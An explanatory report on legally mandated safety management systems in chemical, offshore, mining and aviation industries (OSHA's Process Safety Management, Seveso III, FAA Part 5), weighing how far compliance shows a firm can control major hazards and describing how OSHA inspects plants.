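# Safety management system mandates as evidence of organizational competence

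## Safety management systems and the rules that require them

A safety management system (SMS) is a firm's documented and working arrangements for finding hazards, controlling them, checking the controls and correcting failures. Airlines, refineries, chemical plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have them. In many of these industries the law requires one, and a firm without it is breaking the law even if nothing has ever gone wrong there.

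Definitions of a safety management system differ more in length than in substance. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, a study for Australia's transport accident investigators, starts by defining it as a planned, documented and verifiable method of managing hazards and their risks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, divides the work into four parts. The firm identifies its hazards, acts to maintain its safety performance, monitors and regularly assesses that performance, and keeps improving the system itself. The last part makes the work a cycle, because when a check finds a failed control, someone should look at the hazard again.

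*Safety Management Systems* (2024), the latest rule on the subject from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a hypothetical example. Someone on an aircraft production line calibrates a tool wrongly, and a technician unknowingly uses it to finish an assembly. Later, an airline's pilots notice small, repeated flight-control problems and tell their managers, who report the hazard to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the problem to the tool, corrects its calibration process, inspects its tools more often, identifies the delivered aircraft that may be affected, and sends maintenance instructions to their operators. This response doesn't require unusual talent, but it does require people whose job is to act on such reports and a channel through which the reports reach them.

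The FAA also distinguishes an organization from its products. Its older certification rules require an engine maker to show that the likelihood of dangerous engine failures is below a set level. Under the SMS rule, a company that changes its process for designing engines must also analyse whether the new process could produce an unsafe engine. This second requirement concerns organizational competence, which is a firm's ability to find and control its own major hazards. Organizational competence is distinct from the safety of any one product or plant, because a badly run firm can still make a sound engine, at least for a while.

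### Three ways to regulate grain dust

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts safety rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in: planning, acting or output. American law, for example, uses all three approaches on grain dust, which burns and can explode when a cloud of it forms in an enclosed space. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, covers this danger in its *Grain handling facilities* standard.

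Some of that standard is technology-based, meaning it prescribes equipment or specific steps. J. J. Keller's *Grain handling* summarizes two such requirements that an inspector can check by looking: operators must put a monitoring device on every fabric dust filter, and they must fit the machinery that processes the grain stream with a means of removing iron and steel.

Another part is performance-based, meaning it sets a level and leaves the method to the firm. OSHA (1994) recounted in a later notice that the standard required grain elevators to start cleaning whenever dust in certain "priority housekeeping areas" reached a depth of 1/8 inch, about three millimetres. Operators choose how to keep the dust below that depth, and an inspector can check compliance by measuring it.

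Operators must also write a housekeeping programme and carry it out. This is management-based regulation, which requires a firm to plan and manage its own risks without prescribing the equipment or setting a numerical outcome. The inspector's job is harder here because a programme can exist on paper and be useless, so the inspector has to judge its content and find out whether the staff follow it.

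In this example, dust depth is only a proxy for explosions, the outcome that matters, and the housekeeping programme addresses only one contributor to the hazard. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter written to help US agencies choose between kinds of rule, handles this by also distinguishing rules aimed at a single pathway to an accident from rules aimed at the whole problem. A full SMS mandate is aimed at the whole problem, because managers must study their entire operation and devise controls for whatever hazards they find. An outcome rule can be equally broad. For example, US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that could kill or seriously harm employees, but lets them decide how.

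SMS mandates let a firm choose its own equipment but prescribe how it manages itself. The National Academies point out that the mandates are therefore only half described by the terms people often use for them, "flexible" or even "performance-based". A refinery under such a mandate may choose its own valves, but it may not skip the hazard study and spend the money on better valves.

Safety management mandates vary in how much they require of firms. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law, the Toxics Use Reduction Act, under which heavy users of toxic chemicals must analyse that use, draw up a plan to reduce it and have a state-authorized planner certify the plan, but do not have to carry it out. The three regimes that matter most here go further and require firms to put their systems into practice: OSHA's Process Safety Management standard (PSM), the European Union's Seveso III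 Directive and the FAA's Part 5.

### How the mandates arose

The idea that firms should answer for their own safety arrangements is usually dated to a British committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. Robens thought there was too much law. Under the older approach, which Thomas calls "boots, belts and buckles", government wrote detailed technical rules for protecting workers, and inspectors enforced them. The committee wanted better safety organization inside firms, more initiative from managers and more participation from employees. Parliament wrote this philosophy into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which required employers to protect their workers as far as was reasonably practicable.

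Industrial accidents also prompted new safety rules. In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after staff had installed a temporary bypass pipe without a proper engineering review. In 1976 a small chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, released a cloud of highly toxic dioxin, and in 1982 the European Community passed the first Seveso Directive. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people.

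Coglianese and Lazer trace the American rule to Bhopal. In 1990, OSHA announced that it was considering a standard for managing chemical processes, and Congress ordered the agency to produce one when it amended the Clean Air Act that same year. OSHA issued PSM in 1992. OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements* explains that Congress meant PSM to protect workers and a closely related rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect the community and environment outside the facility.

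Europe replaced its first directive with Seveso II, which the Council adopted in December 1996 and which bound industry from February 1999 (Wettig and Porter, 1999, *The Seveso II Directive*). According to the preamble, the European Union required management systems because most of the major accidents reported to it had come from "managerial and/or organizational shortcomings". The whole approach rests on this premise, which is weaker than it looks because a study of accidents alone can't show how many firms had the same shortcomings but no accident. Even if the premise is right, a firm ordered to have a management system may not become well managed.

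Seveso III, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), followed in 2012 and took effect in June 2015. Its preamble lists six accidents as evidence of the danger, including those at Enschede, Toulouse and Buncefield. Those three happened after Seveso II became binding, but they are weak evidence against it because the list leaves out any accidents it prevented.

Aviation adopted the idea later. ICAO began requiring its member states to impose safety management systems on operators in 2006, and in 2013 it gathered its safety management standards into Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The FAA started a voluntary pilot project in 2007. Congress told the agency in 2010 to require the systems for airlines, and the FAA did so in 2015 with Part 5. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress ordered the FAA to extend the requirement to aircraft manufacturers.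 The FAA did this in its 2024 rule and chose to include charter, commuter and air tour operators as well.

Thomas found that safety management systems, though widely required, did not rest on a body of research into what works. In Thomas's account, the modern SMS grew out of a haphazard collection of practices that looked like good ones, and regulators bundled them together when firms newly responsible for their own safety asked what they had to do to comply. Much of the bundle is common sense and may well be right, but regulators required it before it had been evaluated.

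### Whom the rules bind

The chemical regimes apply to any site that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. PSM also covers anyone who makes explosives or fireworks. Whether Part 5 applies depends on the type of aviation business. The counts below come from the FAA's 2024 rule, from OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026) and from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

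| Regime | Whom it binds | Latest count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM | US employers with listed chemicals or flammables above set quantities, and makers of explosives and fireworks | About 9,100 sites, leaving out California, Delaware and New Jersey | OSHA |
| Seveso III | Operators of EU sites with dangerous substances above set quantities | 11,059 sites in 2022 | European Commission |
| Part 5, from 2015 | US airlines operating under Part 121 of the aviation rules | All such airlines | FAA |
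| Part 5, added in 2024 | Charter and commuter operators | About 1,848 firms | FAA |
| Part 5, added in 2024 | Commercial air tour operators | About 694 firms | FAA |
| Part 5, added in 2024 | Certain holders of aircraft, engine or propeller design and production certificates | About 65 firms | FAA |

The PSM figure is more of an estimate than the others because OSHA does not have a full list of the sites it regulates, although the regime is more than thirty years old. OSHA instead starts from the EPA's database of chemical sites, which covers a different list of substances. To the 6,028 sites in the EPA's highest-risk programme it adds 2,942 more, mostly by applying percentages that its technical staff judge reasonable, such as 10 percent extra for reactive chemicals and 25 percent for flammable liquids that the EPA does not cover. An allowance for new sites brings the total to 9,144. The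 American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, objected to the use of EPA data as a stand-in, and OSHA replied that it knew of nothing better.

The European count is firmer and includes more than chemical factories. According to the European Commission, the most common activities are power generation, supply and distribution (15 percent of sites), fuel storage (11 percent), and wholesale and retail (9 percent). About 43 percent of the sites are "upper-tier", meaning they hold larger quantities and face stricter duties.

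Claims about organizational competence need to distinguish sites from firms. A company with thirty refineries appears thirty times in the chemical counts, and each site could have a decent system while head office underfunds all of them. In aviation, the organization may be only one person or a handful of people. Of the charter and commuter operators that the FAA brought under its rule, 275 have one employee and another 812 have two to nine, together nearly three in five. The agency excused certain single-pilot operators from parts of the rule because a reporting channel is of little use to someone working alone.

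### Major accidents and everyday injuries

These rules exist to prevent major accidents, which are rare but potentially catastrophic events such as explosions, toxic releases and air crashes. Falls, cuts and strained backs are a separate problem, as the FAA states directly. It lets companies leave slip-and-fall accidents on their own property out of the system. PSM likewise concerns catastrophic chemical releases, although the agency responsible for it spends much of its time on ordinary workplace injuries.

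Safety management systems meant to prevent injuries are easy to confuse with those meant to prevent disasters because the paperwork looks alike. Thomas notes that both kinds have kept much the same structure and components, even though the demands on them are very different. Australia wrote its general standards for such systems around ordinary workplace health and safety, whereas elsewhere catastrophes had prompted them.

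In practice, the two differ in how much can be learned from a firm's record. A large employer has injuries every year, so its managers can count them, compare sites and see whether a new precaution helped. Major accidents are too rare for that. By the FAA's figures, about 1,848 charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents of all kinds from 2015 to 2019, or roughly one per operator every 43 years. Assuming, as a simplification, that accidents happen at random and all operators are the same size, an average operator has a 79 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, and one twice as dangerous has a 63 percent chance. A decade without accidents therefore does little to show which kind of operator a firm is. Most of those 215 accidents were also far smaller than the disasters that led to the chemical rules.

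A low injury rate doesn't show that a firm can prevent major accidents, because the precautions that prevent falls, such as handrails and good boots, do nothing about a corroded pipe or a badly designed flight-control system.

### From having a system to controlling the hazard

A regulator, an insurer or a neighbour of the plant can't wait to see whether a firm is competent, so the required safety management system is the obvious thing to look at. It exists before any accident, it leaves records, and an outsider with legal powers can inspect it. It is therefore tempting to infer that a firm with the required system can control its major hazards.

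A required safety management system is evidence of a firm's competence only if the system works. The firm's hazard studies must have found the actual dangers, including any that are new to the industry, and its controls must be good enough for those dangers. Staff must use the controls even on a night shift when production is behind schedule, and managers must hear about failures and spend money on fixing them. An inspector cannot establish any of this by confirming that the documents exist, but can learn much more by comparing the hazard study with the plant, questioning the operators and tracing a few old recommendations through to the finished repair.

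## Three views of what a mandated system proves

People who study these rules disagree about how much a required safety management system shows about the firm that runs it. Some think it is good evidence of competence, because most major accidents stem from bad management. Others would accept it as evidence only after a skilled regulator and an outspoken workforce had tested it. Sceptics think it mainly shows that the firm can produce a system. Most of these writers asked whether the rules work rather than what an outsider may infer from compliance, but their answers to the first question bear on the second.

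### Bad management as the root cause

Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process*, set out the reasoning behind the optimistic view. The first chemical safety laws, such as the original Seveso Directive, concentrated on better technical control of individual processes. Catastrophes continued, and specialists began to ask why nobody had prevented the equipment failures and operator mistakes behind them. For example, a pipe might corrode unnoticed and burst because managers had never drawn up an inspection schedule. Introducing a schedule protects all the pipes, including those that have not yet failed, while replacing the burst pipe fixes only that one.

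Rosenthal and colleagues collected supporting figures. European officials who wrote guidance for Seveso II reported that management failures had contributed to more than 85 percent of the major accidents notified to them. Drogaris, who analyzed European accidents notified before 1991, put the share at about 90 percent of those with known causes.

The argument also rests on how major accidents happen. A major chemical accident generally follows the failure of several barriers, one at a time and over a long period, whereas a fall or a cut often needs only one precaution to fail. Many of these barrier failures do not spoil the product or slow production, so they are easy to miss unless it is somebody's job to look for them, and a working safety management system assigns that job. If looking for these failures is what prevents major accidents, a firm with a working system has the ability that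 an outsider wants to know about.

*Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) summarizes Coglianese and Lazer's argument that management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ widely and performance is hard to measure. A regulator could prescribe equipment if all plants were alike, or set a limit if it could measure the danger. Where it can do neither, the best thing left to examine is how the firm manages its hazards, which the firm knows far better than the regulator does. But this makes proof difficult, because a regulator that can't measure the danger also can't easily check whether the management system has reduced it.

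The 85 and 90 percent figures deserve some suspicion. The industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety treated the claim that management system failures cause accidents as an "axiom" of incident investigation, and wrote that investigators can invariably find some part of the system that could have prevented the accident if it had worked. Investigators who start from that axiom will find management failures nearly everywhere, including in accidents that a well-run firm might also have had. Companies' own investigations have the opposite bias. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, they rarely blame the management system because that finding could hurt the company in court.

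Rosenthal and colleagues think that an effective system prevents accidents, but they concede that accident records had not improved as regulators predicted when the rules took effect. Either the theory was wrong or the rules had failed to give firms effective systems. They choose the second explanation and suppose that many firms, perhaps most, did not have an effective system in operation. They add that neither the European Union nor the EPA seems to have written requirements that let anyone tell good systems from bad ones in advance. So even these defenders of the theory do not think that compliance proves competence, and they think that someone still has to work out how to recognize an effective system.

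The researchers proposed confidentially surveying employees at 100 American chemical sites that had reported a serious accident and 100 similar sites that had not, to see which answers differed between the two groups. Unlike the accident figures, this comparison would include badly managed sites that had been lucky. They needed a national database to find enough cases, since its average site reported such an accident only about once in 40 years.

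### A system that others have tested

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a National Academies report from the Transportation Research Board, contains the framework for sorting rules by their design. Its committee of fourteen, which included Coglianese, studied five regulators of pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. The committee thought management mandates could deal with risks that no regulator would know enough about to write a specific rule, provided the regulator could enforce the mandate and the firm could carry it out. Otherwise, the regulator should worry that the rule will achieve less than hoped.

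The committee worried about what some people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping", documenting a management system at length while doing something else in practice. Whether an inspector would catch this depends on the inspection. The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, has two very different inspection guides for its management rules. The one for local gas networks, which state inspectors use, is an 11-page form with about 50 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions include whether the written procedures contain a method for ranking threats and whether the operator wrote its plan with a commercially available template.

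Federal auditors of interstate gas transmission lines use a 132-page guide. They interview staff, review records, and check whether the operator has considered how threats might interact and whether its data are accurate. They are supposed to continue until they understand how committed the operator is to complying, or how well its programme works.

An operator that passes the short inspection has shown that its plan contains the right parts, and passing the long inspection shows more, although the committee said it was unclear whether the longer guide was better suited to enforcing the rule. The rules for local networks are simpler, but the agency apparently chose the short form partly because it could not expect every state to have staff capable of the full audit. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that a single audit of an operator's management systems could take nearly a year.

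After disasters on North Sea platforms in the 1980s, Britain and Norway made management rules central to offshore safety and paid for engineers and other specialists to replace inspectors who worked from checklists. A British operator has to argue in a "safety case", typically several hundred pages long, that it has found and controlled the major hazards of a particular installation. British inspectors then spend two or three days at a time on installations, comparing what the operator promised with what its staff do. Norway goes further and places teams of specialists in operators' onshore control rooms. The US offshore regulator had about 120 inspectors for more than 2,000 installations, and their visits were short.

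Worker involvement is the other part of the test. British operators must consult workers' safety representatives when they prepare a safety case but need not accept their advice, and a Norwegian application must include a statement from the employees' elected representatives. Union officials told the committee that workers disliked the change at first. Under the old rules, workers knew clearly what the employer had to do, and they feared that operators would now write plans that workers could not judge. Their involvement matters more because British safety cases are not public, so few people outside management and the regulator can object.

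The committee had little evidence that its tests pick out the safer firms, which weakens this view. It relied heavily on briefings, in which North Sea officials, companies and unions all said that risk had fallen but admitted that they could not easily measure by how much. The committee was not asked to compare how effective the different regimes were. It gave a good and useful account of what a serious examination involves, but a firm that passes one could still have missed its worst hazard.

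### The ability to produce a system

Sceptics are more interested in what happens after head office issues the manual. Gunningham and Sinclair studied two Australian mining companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They spent two days at each of 13 mines and interviewed 151 people there, usually about as many managers as workers. They also interviewed 12 people from corporate management.

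Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of Minerals Inc's mines by injuries and audit scores over five years and found that the worst performed twice as badly as the best, even though all five were under the same safety standards and audits. The company's head office had introduced the standards about seven years earlier, along with a management system at every mine, regular audits and an electronic database. The company's injury record had improved, some of its mines had won industry awards, and its managers thought it was well ahead of what the law required.

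They concluded that the most important difference was trust. Workers at the three low-ranked mines deeply distrusted management, unlike those at the two high-ranked mines. This deprived the system of information, because workers who feared they might "get nailed for something" were less likely to report incidents. The deputies who supervised crews underground had come from those crews and had divided loyalties between them and management. Several deputies said that a superior had humiliated them for putting safety before production. Some middle managers regarded the system as paper shuffling and let overdue safety tasks pile up.

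At Coal Company, there was also mistrust between the mines and head office. The company had long let its mines manage safety in their own ways, and it began to impose common standards partly because new government rules emphasized management systems. Of the two cases, Coal Company's is therefore closer to a legal mandate. One corporate leader admitted to having no aptitude for safety management systems and to losing interest in the charts. A mine manager predicted that the corporate standards would have no effect at that mine.

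The most telling evidence comes from a site where miners had to write a safety analysis on a small card at the start of each shift and before each new job. They told Gunningham and Sinclair that it was common to take a week's worth of cards home and fill them in ahead of time. An auditor who counted the cards would have found none missing. Gunningham and Sinclair call this ritualism, and they found it among middle managers as well as miners.

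Gunningham and Sinclair do not conclude that management systems are useless or that governments should go back to detailed rules. Systems worked at the best mines, where managers answered complaints even when they could do nothing about them, and involved workers early in new safety programmes. One of these mines had shut down completely, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Gunningham and Sinclair also reject the excuse that the failures came only from poor execution at the top, since Minerals Inc had a capable head office that had spent heavily on its system.

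The study has several limitations. Its rankings used ordinary injuries, which are poor evidence about explosions and mine floods. Mistrust may result from bad safety as well as cause it. Australian mining also has an unusually bitter history of strikes and disasters, and Gunningham and Sinclair say they cannot tell whether other industries are similar.

One of their findings helps the National Academies committee's case. A later audit programme run by Minerals Inc's international headquarters supported their ranking, and senior managers at Coal Company broadly agreed on which of their own mines were the best and worst. People with enough knowledge could tell the mines apart, but not by asking which ones had a system.

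Hale, Borys and Adams give a broader reason for doubt in *Safety regulation*. People need time, motivation, competence and authority to turn a general mandate into specific working rules. A mandate therefore assumes some of the competence that outsiders want it to demonstrate. They also cite studies in which firms obeyed the letter of imposed rules but ignored the spirit, though this criticism is mainly of detailed rules. Many European countries and Australia moved towards management rules partly to get away from detailed ones.

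A firm can also run its safety system sincerely but direct it at the wrong hazards. Rosenthal and colleagues quoted the safety researcher Hopkins on the 1998 fire at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, which killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for 19 days. Esso had an enviable record on lost-time injuries. Hopkins thought it was part of the problem, because firms attend to what they measure and can grow complacent about the rest. Many specialists agree, though Rosenthal and colleagues noted that nobody seemed to have supported the idea with data.

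Evidence from environmental regulation supports a view between hope and scepticism. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash found that these strategies can improve firms' performance, but not reliably enough for society to depend mainly on them for protection.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on facts, starting with what inspectors examine. If they only check for the elements of a written plan, the sceptics are right about what a pass shows, even when the firm is excellent. OSHA, the Seveso authorities and the aviation regulators may well differ in how far they look beyond the paperwork.

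It also matters who reads the documents before a firm starts operating, and whether that person can refuse approval. A firm that only files a declaration hasn't had to convince anyone. Approval is better evidence, but only if the reviewer understands the technology well enough to spot a bad argument, which is the issue in the Boeing case.

The National Academies committee and Gunningham and Sinclair all think workers' cooperation is vital. They leave open whether a legal right to be consulted, or a confidential way to report problems, is enough to get workers to speak up when they distrust their managers. If trust has to come first, a regulator can do much less to get workers to speak up.

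Penalties could strengthen or weaken a mandated system. Fines and orders to stop operating give a firm a reason to follow its own plan. But the Transportation Research Board committee warned that a firm facing harsh punishment for missing its own targets may set easier ones. Gunningham and Sinclair also argue that heavy surveillance creates the mistrust that ruined the systems they saw.

The three views imply different trends in major accidents. If mandates make firms competent, accidents should have become rarer after the rules took effect. If mandates work only under capable regulators, the improvement should appear mainly where those regulators are. Sceptics would expect little improvement anywhere. The accident record is not a decisive test, however, because Rosenthal and colleagues can always explain disappointing results by saying that firms never adopted effective systems.

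Finally, all these writers studied industries that repeat fairly well-understood operations, such as refining oil or digging coal. An organization doing research may face hazards nobody has seen before, and people disagree about whether the same rules would provide any evidence of a frontier AI developer's competence.

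## OSHA's fourteen elements and how they are inspected

OSHA's Process Safety Management standard has fourteen elements, paragraphs (c) to (p) of section 1910.119 in the federal regulations. The table below summarizes them from eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online text of the standard as it stood in August 2026. The standard defines a "process" as any activity involving a listed chemical, so a storage tank can count as well as a reactor.

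| Element | What the employer must do | Record | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Employee participation | Consult workers on the hazard analyses and the other elements, and give them access to the results | Written plan of action | None fixed |
| (d) Process safety information | Compile the facts about the chemicals, the technology and the equipment | Written file with diagrams, safe limits and design codes | Before any hazard analysis |
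| (e) Process hazard analysis | Have a qualified team study the hazards, and resolve its recommendations | Analyses and resolutions, kept for the life of the process | Renewed at least every five years |
| (f) Operating procedures | Write clear steps for start-up, normal running, shutdown and emergencies | Written procedures | Certified as current every year |
| (g) Training | Train operators before they work on a process | Name, date and how the employer checked understanding | Refresher at least every three years |
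| (h) Contractors | Evaluate contractors' safety records, tell them the hazards and check their performance | Log of contract workers' injuries and illnesses | "Periodically" |
| (i) Pre-startup safety review | Confirm that new or significantly modified plant matches its design and that staff are ready | None named | Before hazardous chemicals go in |
| (j) Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair vessels, pipes, relief devices, controls and pumps | Written procedures and a record of every test | As manufacturers and good engineering practice advise |
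| (k) Hot work permit | Issue a permit for welding, cutting and similar work on or near a process | The permit, kept until the work ends | Every job |
| (l) Management of change | Review every change except a like-for-like replacement | Written procedures and updated information | Before the change |
| (m) Incident investigation | Investigate catastrophic releases and incidents that could have become one | Report, kept for five years | Begun within 48 hours |
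| (n) Emergency planning and response | Plan for emergencies across the whole plant, and for small releases | Emergency action plan | None fixed |
| (o) Compliance audits | Check that the procedures are adequate and that staff follow them | The two latest reports | At least every three years |
| (p) Trade secrets | Give the people doing this work the information they need, even if it is secret | None named | None fixed |

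Most of the elements produce records that an inspector can read, but employers must keep some of them much longer than others. An employer must keep its hazard analyses for as long as the process exists. It may throw away a hot work permit as soon as the work is finished, so an inspector who arrives a week later may find no record of the job.

The elements also depend on one another. The hazard analysis team works from the process safety information, and the operating procedures and training must agree with it. This keeps the system consistent but also spreads mistakes. If the process safety information gives the wrong pressure limit for a vessel, the procedures will repeat the error, the operators will learn it, and all the records will match.

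Judgement matters most in the process hazard analysis. The employer chooses one of six named methods or an equivalent. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through the plant section by section and considers what would happen if the flow were too high, too low or reversed. Whatever the method, at least one team member must know the process being analysed, and one must know the method. The team has to cover earlier incidents, the failure of controls, the location of buildings and equipment, and human factors.

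The standard doesn't set a maximum level of risk for the team to meet. Its nonbinding guidance says that a checklist works well for a stable process but may miss recent changes, and it allows teams of as few as two people. A team can therefore produce a complete-looking report on time whether its analysis is thorough or thin.

The audit has a similar weakness. It has to establish whether the procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them, which is what an outsider would want to know. But the standard requires only that one auditor know the process, so the plant's own employees can do the whole audit.

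### Borrowed engineering standards

PSM requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", or RAGAGEP, and to follow such practices when they inspect and test it. The standard does not specify how thick a pipe must be or how large a relief valve must be. OSHA could hardly have written design rules for every case, because the standard lists more than a hundred chemicals, from ammonia to the nerve agent sarin, and covers sites ranging from cold stores to refineries.

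OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007) defines these practices as ways of designing, running or maintaining equipment that are based on established codes and standards or similar published guidance. The publishers include the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the American Petroleum Institute and the National Fire Protection Association.

The engineering codes give inspectors limits to measure equipment against, which a pure management rule would not. For example, a pipe is deficient if corrosion has made its wall thinner than the limit at which the company should retire it. The employer must correct the deficiency before using the pipe again, or promptly if it takes steps to keep the operation safe in the meantime. If the employer's file contains no limit, OSHA told its inspectors to apply the limits in the codes, so a firm can't avoid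 a deficiency by leaving the limit out of its file.

Meeting a code shows that a plant follows its industry's accepted practice, which may not be good enough. Codes help least with unusual equipment. If equipment was built to codes no longer in use, the employer must decide whether it is safe and document the decision. The guidance gives similar advice for new technology whose design departs from the codes. An industry with few settled codes, such as frontier AI development, would have little accepted practice to draw on.

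### Raising a plant's throughput

Suppose a refinery wants to raise one unit's throughput from 80,000 to 88,000 barrels a day. The standard treats the safe upper limit for flow as part of the technology of the process, so if the new rate exceeds the recorded limit, the refinery is changing its technology and has to go through management of change. This applies even if managers see the increase as ordinary operation because they are only turning up equipment they already own.

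The refinery's procedure must address five matters before the change happens: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to the operating procedures, how long it will take or last, and who must authorize it. The engineers would need to show that the pumps, pipes and heat exchangers can handle the extra flow.

They would also need to consider what the extra flow does in an emergency. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high and must release material fast enough to keep a vessel from bursting. A valve that is large enough at 80,000 barrels a day may be too small at 88,000.

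A careful refinery would bring back its hazard analysis team, including someone who knows the unit, to rework every scenario in which flow matters. The standard does not clearly require this. New facilities must have a completed hazard analysis before start-up, but modified ones need only follow the firm's management-of-change procedure, and the employer decides how thorough that review is. A careless refinery could write "no impact" on the form and wait until the analysis is due for its five-year renewal, by which time the unit might have run at the higher rate for years.

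If the team finds that the valve is too small and recommends a bigger one, the refinery must resolve the recommendation, document what it did and tell the affected workers. It then updates the process safety information with the new flow limits and the new design basis for the relief system. It also revises the operating procedures to give the new limits, what happens if operators exceed them and how to bring the unit back within them. Before the unit restarts, the refinery must train its operators and any maintenance or contract workers whose tasks have changed.

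The last step is the pre-startup safety review, required because the modification changed the process safety information. Before hazardous chemicals go in, the reviewers must confirm that the new valve matches its design specification, that the procedures are in place and adequate, that the refinery has met the management-of-change requirements and that everyone has finished the training. After startup, faster flow may wear out the pipes sooner, so the refinery may have to test them more often.

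Of all this paperwork, the relief valve calculation is probably the most useful to an inspector, who can check it against the industry code and then check the installed valve against it. The signature authorizing the change is less useful because it shows only that somebody signed.

### From the opening conference to the interviews

OSHA's first inspection method, from 1992, was broad and open-ended. OSHA's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017) acknowledges that these inspections took so much staff time that the agency carried out very few of them. In March 2005, operators starting up a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with liquid hydrocarbons. The resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured another 170. By 2007 OSHA had counted 36 fatal or catastrophic chemical releases at refineries since May 1992, more than in the next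 three industries combined.

The agency responded with a national emphasis program, a planned campaign of inspections aimed at one kind of hazard. It inspected every eligible refinery under federal jurisdiction, but each inspection again took a lot of work. OSHA tried a lighter method on other chemical plants in 2009, extended it nationwide in 2011, and brought refineries into the same program in January 2017 under directive CPL 03-00-021.

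Under that directive, OSHA's local offices choose sites to inspect in random order from lists that its head office has sorted by type of plant. The lists leave out sites that have had such an inspection in the past three years, as well as members of the agency's Voluntary Protection Programs, a recognition scheme for employers. OSHA can still inspect members after an accident or a complaint.

Congress also funds OSHA on the condition that it exempt employers with ten or fewer workers from planned inspections if their industry loses fewer workdays to injury than the national average. This is an odd test for a rule about explosions and toxic releases, because ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of either.

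At the opening conference, inspectors check that the standard applies by asking for a list of the chemicals on site and their maximum quantities. They then ask managers to explain which catastrophic releases could happen and what controls should prevent them. The directive presents this as a way for inspectors to learn the basics, but it could also show whether managers understand the plant's hazard analysis, which a consultant may have written. The inspectors also ask for a briefing on the safety programme and the name of the person responsible for each element.

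During a first walk around the plant, inspectors look for differences between the briefing and what they see. They watch for corroded or leaking equipment, pipes that a vehicle could hit, and vents that discharge into the open air. They also note where control rooms and trailers are, because at Texas City the company had put non-essential staff in trailers too close to the unit that exploded. They ask employees and contract workers about weaknesses in the programme.

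The team leader then chooses one or more units to examine closely. The leader should try to find the most hazardous unit, using near-miss reports, the age of the equipment, unresolved issues from the plant's own audits, and the views of operators and workers' representatives. The unit should normally differ from the one examined in the previous inspection. The plant therefore can't direct the inspectors to its best unit, although a good result for one unit is limited evidence about the others.

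Inspectors wait until then to request that unit's detailed records. These include piping diagrams, operating limits, incident reports, and the first and latest hazard analyses with their worksheets, recommendations and schedules for action. Inspectors also ask for a list of everyone who operates the unit, with their shifts, start dates and supervisors. The list would let them pick people to interview without relying on management, and check whether the newest operator has a training record.

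Inspectors test compliance using what OSHA calls dynamic lists, sets of specific questions with guidance on which documents to review, what to ask workers and how to verify that the plant does what it has written down. OSHA's head office updates the lists periodically and posts them on its internal website about a week before they take effect, but does not publish them. It did publish a list for refineries in 2007, which covered 18 subjects, starting with management of change. Keeping the questions secret makes the answers better evidence, because a plant that doesn't know which parts of its system inspectors will examine has more reason to maintain all of it.

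At the refinery in the example, an inspector could read the management-of-change file, find the relief valve, and ask a night-shift operator what the new flow limit is. The inspector would learn more about the refinery from these three checks, which would take about an afternoon, than from its written procedure for managing change.

If inspectors find many deficiencies, or signs of trouble elsewhere in the plant, they can extend the inspection after consulting the head of the local OSHA office. They also inspect contractors working on or next to the unit and check whether hazards that OSHA cited in the previous six years are still there. The directive treats any violation of the standard as likely to cause death or serious physical harm, so inspectors should normally class even an apparent paperwork fault as at least serious.

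### What OSHA found

The 2017 directive instructs inspectors to put implementation ahead of documentation because OSHA had learned from past inspections of refineries and large chemical plants that employers "may have an extensive written process safety management program" without carrying it out well enough. The 2007 refinery programme already had a section on this emphasis.

This finding strongly supports the sceptics on one point, that a long document is poor evidence of what happens in the plant. The regulator itself reached that conclusion about large companies in a hazardous industry that had been under the standard for years. But OSHA wrote "may have" and gave no figure, so the finding doesn't show whether the gap between documents and practice existed at most plants or a troubling minority. Inspectors were also able to detect the gap, as those who trust a well-tested system would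 expect.

From 2010 until it wrote the directive, OSHA brought 69 larger enforcement actions, or "significant" cases, against chemical companies inspected under the programme, and 24 against refinery employers. The directive does not give the total number of inspections, so these figures don't give a failure rate. It also does not break down the citations by element, which would help show whether firms struggle more with, say, hazard analysis or maintenance.

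Even a breakdown by element would need careful reading, because inspectors who work from a list of questions find more violations of the elements the list covers. One physical fault can also break several rules. An undersized relief valve might lead to a citation for poor process safety information, a weak hazard analysis or a careless review of a change, depending on how the inspector writes it up.

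### The rules in late 2026

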